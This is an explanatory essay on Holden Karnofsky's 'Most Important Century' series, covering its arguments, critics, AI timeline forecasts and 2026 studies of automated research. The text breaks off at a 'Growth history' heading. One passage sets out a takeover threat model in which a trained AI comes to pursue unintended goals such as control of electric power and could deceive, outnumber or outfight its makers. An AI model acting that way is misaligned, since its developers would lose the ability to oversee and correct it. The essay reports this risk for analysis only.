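# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series: its argument, evidence and critics

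## What the series claims, and two ways of combining arguments

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky published the "Most Important Century" series, about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AI able to do the work of scientists and engineers will probably arrive this century, and that it could speed up progress enough to make the future radically unfamiliar. He concludes that people alive today may have an unusual influence on everything that follows. He thinks this scenario is likely enough to deserve far more attention than it gets.

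Karnofsky had spent most of his career on the more down-to-earth question of how to do as much good as possible with a given sum of money. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence about their results, and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder willing to take more risks. In 2021 he was running Open Philanthropy, whose staff wrote most of the technical reports that the series relies on. He has since moved to Anthropic, an AI company. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, six months after he joined, he describes his job there and mentions that he is married to the company's president.

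The series grew out of a worry about Open Philanthropy's own decisions. In a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he recalled that the funder was already committing large amounts of money and talent based on the most-important-century hypothesis, while the reasoning for it was in informal conversations and shared documents that skeptics could not examine. Open Philanthropy set up a research team, Worldview Investigations, to write the reasoning down. The team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the argument even if they did not trust the staff, and then either accept it or show where it went wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who later led the team, sums up the hypotheses it studied as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

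Karnofsky wrote the series because the resulting reports were too dense for most lay readers and nobody had fitted them together. On its summary page, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he makes "few-to-no claims to originality" and credits the team's reports and years of discussion among effective altruists, people who try to find ways to do the most good. The series is thus a synthesis by the head of an organization that had already acted on the conclusion, and it isn't an independent check on the research.

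### The layout of the series

Karnofsky launched his blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021 and announced about ten pieces in its *First Post* (2021). He ended up with eleven, plus a guest post and six supplements, and published the last of the eleven in mid-September. His roadmap, Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series*, arranges them in four blocks.

In the opening block, on our unusual era, Karnofsky argues that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy one day and that no other life form seems to have done so yet, which puts everyone now alive very near the start of something enormous. He also introduces digital people, computer simulations of human minds that could be copied and run at different speeds. The next block covers the potential for acceleration. Economic growth has been so fast in recent generations that it cannot last (the galaxy does not hold enough atoms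 to sustain it for another 10,000 years), so Karnofsky expects stagnation, explosion or collapse at some point. He describes the kind of AI that could cause the explosion, and the guest post explains why such AI might pursue goals that its makers did not intend.

The next four posts, on forecasting, cover when this AI might arrive, how much proof such a claim needs, and what experts think. The final block, on implications, is cautious. Karnofsky closes with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action because he finds it hard to tell which actions would help and which would do harm. In two supplements with "weak point" in their titles, he concedes that he should have said more about how complete the automation has to be and how AI could lock in a civilization's values.

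### The hypothesis

Throughout the series, Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He uses "PASTA", short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to mean AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* explains that PASTA could be one system or a collection of them, and that it could be narrower than the "artificial general intelligence" people usually argue about.

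In the roadmap he says there is "a good chance" of two things:

1. During this century, humanity develops technologies that bring about a world where today's kind of human is "no longer the main force in world events". The people of this century would be the last humans able to influence how that change comes about.
2. Whatever becomes the main force, whether digital people, misaligned AI or something else, creates highly stable civilizations that populate the whole galaxy for billions of years. This century's transition could shape all of that.

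Each part corresponds to its own sense of "most important century", which Karnofsky explains in a supplement reprinted in the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*. This could be the most important century of all time *for humanity*, because it is humans' best chance to influence a world they will no longer dominate. This sense is relative to a species, and he suggests that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans were emerging. It could also be the most important century *for all intelligent life in the galaxy*, but only if enough lock-in happens now. Lock-in is a state in which a civilization's rulers or values stay fixed for a very long time.

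If something like PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky gives the claim about humanity at least a 50% chance and the claim about the galaxy at least 25%. He also puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. Treating that as a forecast of PASTA and multiplying gives at least one in three for humanity and at least one in six for the galaxy. Karnofsky warns that the conditional odds are rough, and he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call. He also allows that if a civilization of digital people exists by 2080, one of them might call theirs the most important decade, later ones might speak of the most important day, and "they could all be right".

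Karnofsky calls it "very unclear" whether the outcome would be good or bad. He writes that expansion through the galaxy might be bad, especially if it stopped other life from ever emerging. Digital people could live without disease or poverty, or they could live under rulers whom nobody could remove. Either a utopia or a takeover by AI with its own goals would make this the most important century for humanity. "Important" means that a great deal depends on what happens, and that people now alive have some chance of affecting it.

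### A vaccination charity and a space charity

Seven years earlier, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky had discussed how far to trust arguments of this kind. He wanted to explain why GiveWell would not choose between causes on the basis of a single huge number.

In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, combines the guesses in one model of the world and accepts the result. The argument has the form "A, and B, and C; therefore X." In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, sees which choice each one supports, and weighs those conclusions against one another, limiting the weight given to any uncertain perspective.

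Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that humans eventually colonize space.

A sequence thinker estimates the lives that each charity saves per dollar. For Charity A, the thinker calculates this from the cost of a vaccination and the resulting drop in the risk of death, then halves the figure because the evidence may be overstated and halves it again for doubts about the organization, which leaves a quarter. For Charity B, the thinker guesses how much the research raises the odds of colonization and multiplies by the value of colonization in lives. The thinker then makes successive cuts of 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record.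 Together these leave one eight-thousandth of the starting figure. Charity B still wins if its starting figure was more than 2,000 times Charity A's. A guess about the number of people who might one day live across the galaxy can easily make it that large, and in Karnofsky's example Charity B comes out ahead.

A cluster thinker picks Charity A from the same facts. The estimate for vaccination is strikingly good and unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts heavily. The estimate for space research is also good, and still being ahead after all those cuts counts in its favor, but it is so uncertain that it gets little weight. Charity A also seems to be the better organization, and expert opinion and the record of similar charities favor it. The thinker is fairly confident in these signals.

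The choices differ because the cluster thinker limits the influence of an uncertain estimate, however large it is. In another of Karnofsky's illustrations, a cluster thinker gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. A sequence thinker can only reduce the number to account for uncertainty, and a large enough number will still determine the choice. The cluster thinker also doesn't have to consider space colonization improbable, or have any settled view about it.

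Karnofsky says the uncertain estimate lacks robustness, which is roughly the odds that a conclusion would stay the same if one had more information and a better model. Two equally precise estimates can differ in robustness. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone might also give Charity B a 50% chance of failing for a reason nobody has foreseen. A sequence thinker treats both figures the same way by default, even though further study could easily change the charity estimate and will not change the coin's odds. The two styles agree when a calculation is robust enough, as in some engineering.

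He adds a related rule, regression to normality, under which an argument with stranger implications needs more robust support before anyone takes it seriously. One way to apply it is to count "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives being weighed.

### Which style to trust, and for what

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, chiefly because one bad estimate can ruin a chain of reasoning. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which rests on ten propositions that Hanson rates at 50% to 80% each, so their product is between 0.1% and 11%. If just one of them should have been 0.001%, the true answer is tens of thousands of times smaller. Such estimates also tend to be too high, because including an overlooked condition can only lower the product. Karnofsky notes that people who build successful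 forecasting systems guard against such errors by combining several models, and would suspect a coding error if one component came out ten billion times higher than the others.

Readers objected in the comments, including Robert Wiblin, who imagined donors who believe that the universe is only the solar system and decide not to fund a space charity. They then learn that the universe is 10²² times larger. If they have already capped the weight they give to the argument from the size of space, the discovery does not change their decision. Wiblin feared that cluster thinking would fail less often but would fail in the cases where the most is at stake. Karnofsky agreed that both styles of thinking lead to peculiar behavior, but replied that ignoring the discovery could still be rational.

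Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, went after the mathematics. In a companion piece Karnofsky had tried to formalize the cap by weighting each model's estimate *e* by the inverse square of its uncertainty *u*:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose one model estimates a benefit at 1,000, give or take 10, and another estimates it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives about 1,089. Beckstead thought this plainly wrong, because the model with the higher estimate implies that the benefit almost certainly exceeds 1,000. He objected less to the informal version, though he worried that it invites rationalization, since a person with ten arguments can dismiss the loss of any one by pointing to the other nine. His example is a strong objection to the formula. There is still a case for some kind of cap, but how tight to make it is a matter of judgment.

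Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking. In his view, most people defer far too much to convention, and a chain of explicit steps lets someone reach an idea that convention would have ruled out. Others can inspect and dispute the steps. Working through causes also leads to the deep understanding needed to make predictions in unfamiliar conditions, where past patterns are a poor guide. Ideally, he thought, people would use sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to evaluate them.

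### From 2014 to 2021

The series is difficult to judge by the essay's standards. In 2014 Karnofsky used space colonization as an example of a speculative payoff that can outweigh every other consideration, and in 2021 he asked readers to take seriously the idea that this century might decide who fills the galaxy. He writes in the series that the "wildness" of such claims was probably the biggest single reason he doubted them for years.

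The essay leaves room for a change of mind. Karnofsky told readers that persuading a cluster thinker requires reducing the uncertainty in an argument, not just showing that it has no obvious flaw. He also listed ideas that he had first resisted as naïve chains of logic but took seriously once he saw how much work had gone into them, including some effective altruists' views on the worst global catastrophic risks. And he thought it reasonable to promote a new idea that was probably flawed if doing so exposed it to testing. In the roadmap, Karnofsky similarly says he hopes for criticism that might change his mind. But by then Open Philanthropy was moving large sums on the strength of the hypothesis, which goes beyond inviting criticism. By the essay's own rule, a conclusion this strange needs unusually robust support, however high the stakes.

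## Why automated research could make one century decisive

Karnofsky's first reply to the suspicion that his claim is too strange is that every alternative is strange as well.

### An empty galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky starts from two observations. Expansion through the galaxy looks feasible, because spacecraft could carry robots that mine materials, build computers and run settlements on energy from stars. The galaxy also looks empty, although it has hundreds of billions of stars where someone else could have started expanding long ago. If both are right, people alive today are near the start of a period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up, and that period is short compared with the universe's age of almost 14 billion years. Karnofsky allows 1.4 billion years for it, based on the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and thinks the true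 figure is probably far lower.

Karnofsky also considers a "conservative" view, in which AI has deep limits, civilizations will fall and rise many times, and expansion through the galaxy is 100,000 years away. That is ten times as long as human civilization has existed, but less than a pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy. People who hold this view still have to believe that they live just before the most dramatic change in the galaxy's history.

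On the "skeptical" view, expansion through the galaxy never happens. Settlements might be impossible to build, or to maintain for billions of years. Perhaps nobody will want them. Humanity might destroy itself, though it would have to leave no intelligent machines behind, since those could expand instead. Another species might get there first, or might already be here in hiding and leaving a vast amount of visible starlight unused. Karnofsky gives these and similar possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But he thinks it would be wild to be nearly certain that expansion won't happen, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of people in the far future, or aliens.

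Karnofsky can imagine situations that would not be wild, such as living in a crowded galaxy with a long recorded history, or in a world where space travel and computers never looked possible. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations. He favors the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that the hardest steps toward a galactic civilization are behind us. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his view substantially, because whatever had stopped others from spreading across the galaxy would probably stop us too.

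This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans cannot be living at an unusual time, but it gives much less reason to single out the present century. Someone who expects expansion within 100,000 years could place it in any of a thousand centuries, and Karnofsky grants that such a view is less urgent for our generation.

### The odds against any one century

One objection is that any given century is very unlikely to be the most important one. If civilization lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, so the prior (the probability before considering any specific evidence) that ours is the most important is below 1 in 10,000,000. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky associates this objection with the philosopher William MacAskill, who counts people instead of centuries in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

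MacAskill measures people's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending resources directly rather than investing them for later. If humans settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion future people. Any given person's chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion future people, the chance would still be one in a hundred million.

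Low odds alone don't rule out the claim that we live at the turning point of history, because any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely unlikely beforehand. But MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". He thinks people who reach this conclusion are more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right, just as a deck in perfect order is more likely to be unshuffled than to have landed that way by chance. He suspects two biases in particular: present events are easier to see than past or future ones, and people who want more done about extinction risk have a motive to overrate it.

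MacAskill measures the evidence with a Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 is conventionally called "decisive". MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can supply a factor millions of times larger than a trial's.

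Karnofsky replies that centuries differ. If billions of years lie ahead, people alive now are among the earliest, and only an early century can launch a galactic civilization. Humans went from the first civilizations to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. He thinks it reasonable to expect a launch within the next 100,000 years (1,000 centuries), or to give a 10% chance to a launch within the next 10,000 years (100 centuries). Either way, the chance for each century is about 1 in 1,000.

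In the same post he puts the chance that this is the most important century, "in one sense or another", at 15–30%, and admits that he is still about 100 times short. The gap is somewhat larger in odds. The remaining evidence has to raise them from 1:999 (a chance of 1 in 1,000) to between 15:85 and 30:70, which means multiplying them by roughly 180 to 430. On MacAskill's scale, five or six independent trials would provide that much evidence, whereas a prior of 1 in 10,000,000 would have required a factor in the millions.

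The new starting point assumes that a launch will happen in one of the 1,000 centuries, but Karnofsky thinks it more likely than not that there will never be one. For the claim about the galaxy, allowing for that lowers the prior to 1 in 2,000 or less and at least doubles the factor required.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) gives another argument against the low prior. MacAskill assumes an enormous future population, but many people who think the present is critical think so because humanity might die out soon. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. Mogensen shows that the prior should be E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* across all possible futures, and that MacAskill's reasoning can lead people to use 1/E(*N*), one divided by the average *N*. Short futures contribute most to the correct figure. A 10% chance that the present 7.7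 billion people are the last contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. This supports Karnofsky's claim about humanity more than his claim about the galaxy, because the futures that raise the prior are the ones in which hardly anyone comes after us.

MacAskill accepts that because everyone still lives on one planet, we should be much more inclined to think our time is unusually influential. He considers today's fast growth the strongest argument against his view, because a period of rapid invention is more likely to produce a critical technology. But he thinks these facts point to the next few thousand years in general. He also expects later people to know more than we do, as we know more than Europeans did in 1600, so a patient altruist might invest money and let them decide how to spend it. This works only if people with similar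 values are still in charge when the money is spent, and Karnofsky doubts that they will be. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of his paper, MacAskill accepts that even a small chance of living at a time of unusual extinction or lock-in risk could be enough to justify working on those risks. A low prior is therefore a better reason to doubt Karnofsky's hypothesis than to ignore it.

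### More minds, more ideas

To close a gap of several hundred, Karnofsky needs a specific reason to expect a break with the past this century. His reason is a feedback loop, which he explains in *The Duplicator* using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person.

In standard economic models, total output depends on labor, capital (machines, energy and everything else that is not labor) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labor and capital produces. A larger population supplies more labor and also raises productivity, because people have ideas. If higher output then leads to more people, population and output keep increasing each other.

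His illustration begins with two people and two units of food. Each person has an idea that doubles production, which raises it to eight units, enough to support eight people. Each of the eight then has an idea. The easy ideas are gone by now, so each new one raises production by only half, but together they still raise it to about 205 units (8 × 1.5⁸), enough to support 205 people with 205 ideas.

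On this account, more output led to more people for most of history, and growth sped up, although economists dispute how well the data fit. This feedback loop broke with the demographic transition, when people had fewer children as they became richer. Extra output went into higher living standards, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Unlike children, who take a lot of time and money to raise and many years to grow up, copies of AI systems would start work at once.

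In a second example, 100 people produce 100 units a year and can make one duplicate for every 10 units. They also have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. The next year 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all, so they can make more duplicates, who have more ideas. The growth rate keeps climbing until the numbers overflow the spreadsheet. When Karnofsky made the population grow exponentially, the spreadsheet ran for about 1,000 simulated years without that problem. A real economy would run into physical limits, but he thinks it could double every year or even every month before reaching them.

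The loop accelerates only if the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Karnofsky mentions this condition in a footnote, though the result depends on it.

The Duplicator is hypothetical, but software is easy to copy. Although computers already contribute to innovation, Karnofsky thinks they have not restarted the loop because humans still do some of the necessary work and the human population grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit by automating all the work. Such systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and use their ideas to make more and better PASTA systems. They would only need to be as good as humans at making more PASTA, not cleverer than humans or able to modify themselves.

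He also sketches how ordinary machine learning might automate research. Developers could train separate systems to write papers, design manufacturing processes and criticize blueprints, then train "manager" systems to divide up the work. They could also train "judge" systems to assess whether a paper is original or contains errors, and use those assessments to train better paper-writing systems.

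### A world that humans no longer run

Faster science would matter most for the technologies it led to, which might include digital people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines simulated humans who run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than biological ones. A digital person facing a hard problem could make hundreds of temporary copies, have each try a different approach, and then duplicate the most successful one. Digital people could live wherever computers can run, so they would be much better suited to space than biological humans. If their numbers grew with their output, biological humans would soon be a small minority.

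Misaligned AI could also take over. Developers train AI systems by trial and error and know little about how the finished systems work, so PASTA might end up with goals that nobody chose. In Karnofsky's example, a system gets a positive training signal whenever its actions happen to give it control of more electric power, and it comes to pursue electric power for its own sake. Similarly, natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but many people care more about status or enjoyment. People might not notice the unintended goals until the system was powerful enough to deceive, outnumber or outfight its makers.

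Lock-in would make the outcome last. Rulers have often wanted to keep things as they were, and Karnofsky thinks digital people could make this possible. A digital ruler would not have to age or die. Whoever controls the software of a virtual environment could program it to reset whenever something they wanted to preserve was about to change, such as who is in power or which religion is dominant. An outsider could still destroy or hack the server, but after a long expansion through space, it might be light-years from anyone who cared. The same method could permanently protect human rights.

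In a November 2021 post, *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky concedes that he had been "pretty hand-wavy" about lock-in and had no in-depth report behind it. He suggests that no past ruler achieved it because rulers died, new generations brought new values, governments could not watch everyone, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles. Digital error correction, which keeps several copies of anything important and restores it after any change, might prevent change for billions of years.

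He finds competition between societies harder to dismiss, a point he credits to a critique on the blog Overcoming Bias. A government with total control at home can still face attack from outside. He replies that competition might end. Whoever built PASTA first, even by a few months, might gain a scientific lead equivalent to several centuries. Or the major powers might agree to divide the galaxy, or settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. If competition did continue, he thinks the result would still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings would fill most of the galaxy. The remaining possibility is a world that stays free and unpredictable. He argues that if this century determines which of these futures comes about, it is the most important one for intelligent life, even if the future turns out to be the free one.

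The last step is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments, that free societies keep getting new chances to choose lock-in while a locked-in society may never be able to undo it. If so, a world still free at the end of this century could lock itself in later, and that later century would be decisive, unless this century's safeguards were permanent. Karnofsky says he is far from confident here, and points out that the claim about humanity does not depend on lock-in.

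### How much of research AI can do

Karnofsky considers the other weak point more serious because it raises the question of whether AI would change the world quickly, or even very much. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, published in October 2021, he asks what happens if AI can do only 99% of the work. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory approval, and the last 1% could then delay everything else.

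How much automation can speed up research depends on how long the remaining steps take. Suppose each step has to wait for the one before. If the steps that still need humans take up 1% of the time today, research can become at most 100 times as fast, however much the other steps speed up. If construction, trials and approvals take up half the time and can't be sped up, research can become at most twice as fast. Even an AI that could do every human task would have to wait for physical experiments to finish.

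Karnofsky accepts the objection as "about right", but replies that automation could be extreme in a few areas without covering the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these would supply the energy, materials and computing power for more AI. He admits that he has not shown how each activity would escape its bottlenecks, and that he is relying partly on conversations and on his sense of who is well informed. His reply reduces how much would need to be automated, but everything on his list is hardware, and developing hardware requires building and testing it.

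Studies from 2026 provide evidence about research done entirely on computers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception and flattery of users. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and learning from the scores. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop ideas, which covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from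 did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upward. They also chose problems with public benchmarks, so the agents could find out quickly whether a method had worked. Anthropic, where much of the work took place and where Karnofsky now works, calls the results "early positive signals" and cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

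A more evenly matched comparison also favored AI. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), human experts and AI models designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These tasks, too, had quick feedback and results that are easy to check.

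Models do worse when no such score exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposal experienced researchers would prefer in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human scientists but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human work on expected success. A model that disagrees with experts is not always wrong, but a research program most needs good judgments of expected success, and the "judge"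 systems in Karnofsky's sketch would have to make them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no system tried to sabotage the work, automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next AI was safe, which is one way the misaligned AI in Karnofsky's scenario could arise.

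On the missing 1%, the 2026 results are encouraging for Karnofsky's argument for experiments that a computer can run and score within hours. They don't show how long AI would have to wait for a chip factory, a mine or a regulator.

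## The evidence on when such AI will arrive

A feedback loop in research makes this century special only if it starts before 2100, so a large part of the series is about when it might start. *AI Timelines* collects the evidence in one table. These are Karnofsky's 2021 figures, with his own overall odds in the last row.

| Line of evidence | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (the cost of training a brain-sized AI) | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
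| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Semi-informative priors (years of effort so far, and little else) | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Growth history, projected forward | – | explosive growth in 2043–2065 | – |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

The sources define advanced AI in different ways. Karnofsky treats all their definitions as at least as demanding as PASTA, so the probabilities they give should, if anything, be too low for PASTA.

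### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do. Karnofsky considers her forecast the most informative available, though he admits that it relies on many uncertain estimates and that its method has little track record.

Training takes a huge number of attempts at a task, and each attempt takes more computation with a bigger model. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Cotra judged GPT-3, one of the largest language models of the time, to be slightly smaller than a mouse brain. She assumed a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case digital brains are less efficient than ours.

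Longer tasks also take more computation to learn, because a million attempts at writing a scientific paper require far more of it than a million attempts at telling a cat from a dog. But some long tasks break down into short ones. A model that can add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step. Nobody knew how far this would work for science, so Cotra ran the calculation for several task lengths, from seconds to years. The technical reviewers disputed this part more than any other. She also used other anchors, such as the computation performed by all animals in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average.

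In 2021 the most demanding kind of training would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that computing would get cheaper, that better algorithms would need less of it, and that AI companies' budgets could grow to $1 trillion or more. The forecast date is when those budgets would cover the cost of training. Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

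Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method in 2021. He argued that the brain's use of computation is no guide to when AI will arrive, because AI will use computation differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for 2010–2020. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make Cotra's figures irrelevant. He also pointed out that forecasters tend to put advanced AI about 30 years away, as Cotra's median did.

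In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated. He uses the estimate as a rough limit. If even a very wasteful method becomes affordable by 2060, and researchers have 40 years to find a better one, he would be mildly surprised if they had not built transformative AI by then. He would normally take "mildly surprised" to mean a 60–65% chance that they succeed, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the claim carries a burden of proof. He could sympathize with estimates of 10% to 50% by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, or one in three to 90% by 2100.

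This is a good reply to the prediction that someone will find a better method, since a better method would only bring the date forward. It does less to answer Yudkowsky's other doubt, that the brute-force method might not work however much was spent on it. He suspected that models built like GPT-3 would level off not far above its abilities.

So far Cotra's assumptions have held up better than the date she forecast. Scott Alexander concludes in his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), that AI has improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the research group Epoch later put the figure at about 200%.

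Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a lower rate because she thought progress toward a transformative model might be slower. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

The error had a large effect because it compounds. Cotra expected effective computation, the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If AI in 2020 had a trillionth of the effective computation it needed, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in about 22 years, and 10.7-fold in about 12. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its median forecast was 2043. When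 John Crox ran it with Epoch's figures in 2025, the result was 2030.

Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to a date that early. One bad input ruined her chain of estimates, a risk Karnofsky had warned about in 2014, although this time the mistake made transformative AI look further away. By 2022 she had already moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*. Karnofsky's lower limits still look reasonable, but his upper limit of 50% for 2036 is harder to defend, because anyone who accepts the 2030 median must put the chance by 2036 above that.

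### Expert surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. The surveys instead asked some respondents when machines could be built to carry out any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their dates were more than 60 years later in all three surveys, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Convergence Analysis suggests that the phrase "full automation of labor" made people think about when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. Whatever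 the reason, respondents with settled views would not give dates 60 years apart because of such a small change in the question.

Karnofsky accepts that AI researchers do not seem to be thinking very hard about the question. He also doubts that building AI makes someone good at forecasting it, and compares relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He concludes from the survey only that his odds do not contradict an expert consensus.

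Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, expected a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which it asked 89 of them how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to believe, by various dates, that artificial general intelligence existed. Their median answers were 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, while specialists in the subject said 9%, 46% and 87%. The two groups disagreed a great deal about the next few decades but much less about the century, which is the period that matters most to Karnofsky's hypothesis.

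### Semi-informative priors

In his 2021 report on semi-informative priors, Davidson imagines someone who has been in isolation since AI research began in 1956. Once a year, this person learns how long people have been trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they have put in and whether they have succeeded. Davidson then considers what odds the person should give to its arrival in the coming decades.

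The method comes from the sunrise problem. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. The mathematician Laplace's rule puts the chance that it will fail to rise tomorrow at 1/(*N* + 2). For AI, each year without success counts as another sunrise. After 65 such years, the rule gives a chance of 15/81, or about 19%, that someone will succeed in the next 15 years.

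Laplace's rule sets the odds too high here, because it would also have given AI a 50% chance of success in its first year. In a reply collected in *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*, Davidson agrees that this is too high. If the first-year chance was 1%, for example, the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 falls to 15/179, or about 8%. Davidson tried various assumptions and also measured effort by researchers' time and by computation. Karnofsky reports Davidson's ranges as 1–18% by 2036, 3–25% by 2060 and 5–35% by 2100, around the best guesses in the table.

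Most of the research and computing devoted to building thinking machines has happened recently, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. This is true even if people have been working toward such machines for much longer, perhaps since the start of civilization, because the early years should count for less. Karnofsky concludes that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few.

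When calculated by calendar year, these priors have changed little since 2021. With the 1% starting point, five more years without such AI lower the chance of it arriving in the next year from 1 in 165 to 1 in 170. By design, the method ignores the AI capabilities gained in that time.

Karnofsky has a similar answer for people who say that AI has always been "just around the corner." According to an Open Philanthropy history he cites, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and people now exaggerate how much there was even then. Much of the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercial "expert systems" for narrow purposes, and few experts after 1973 seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

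### Growth history

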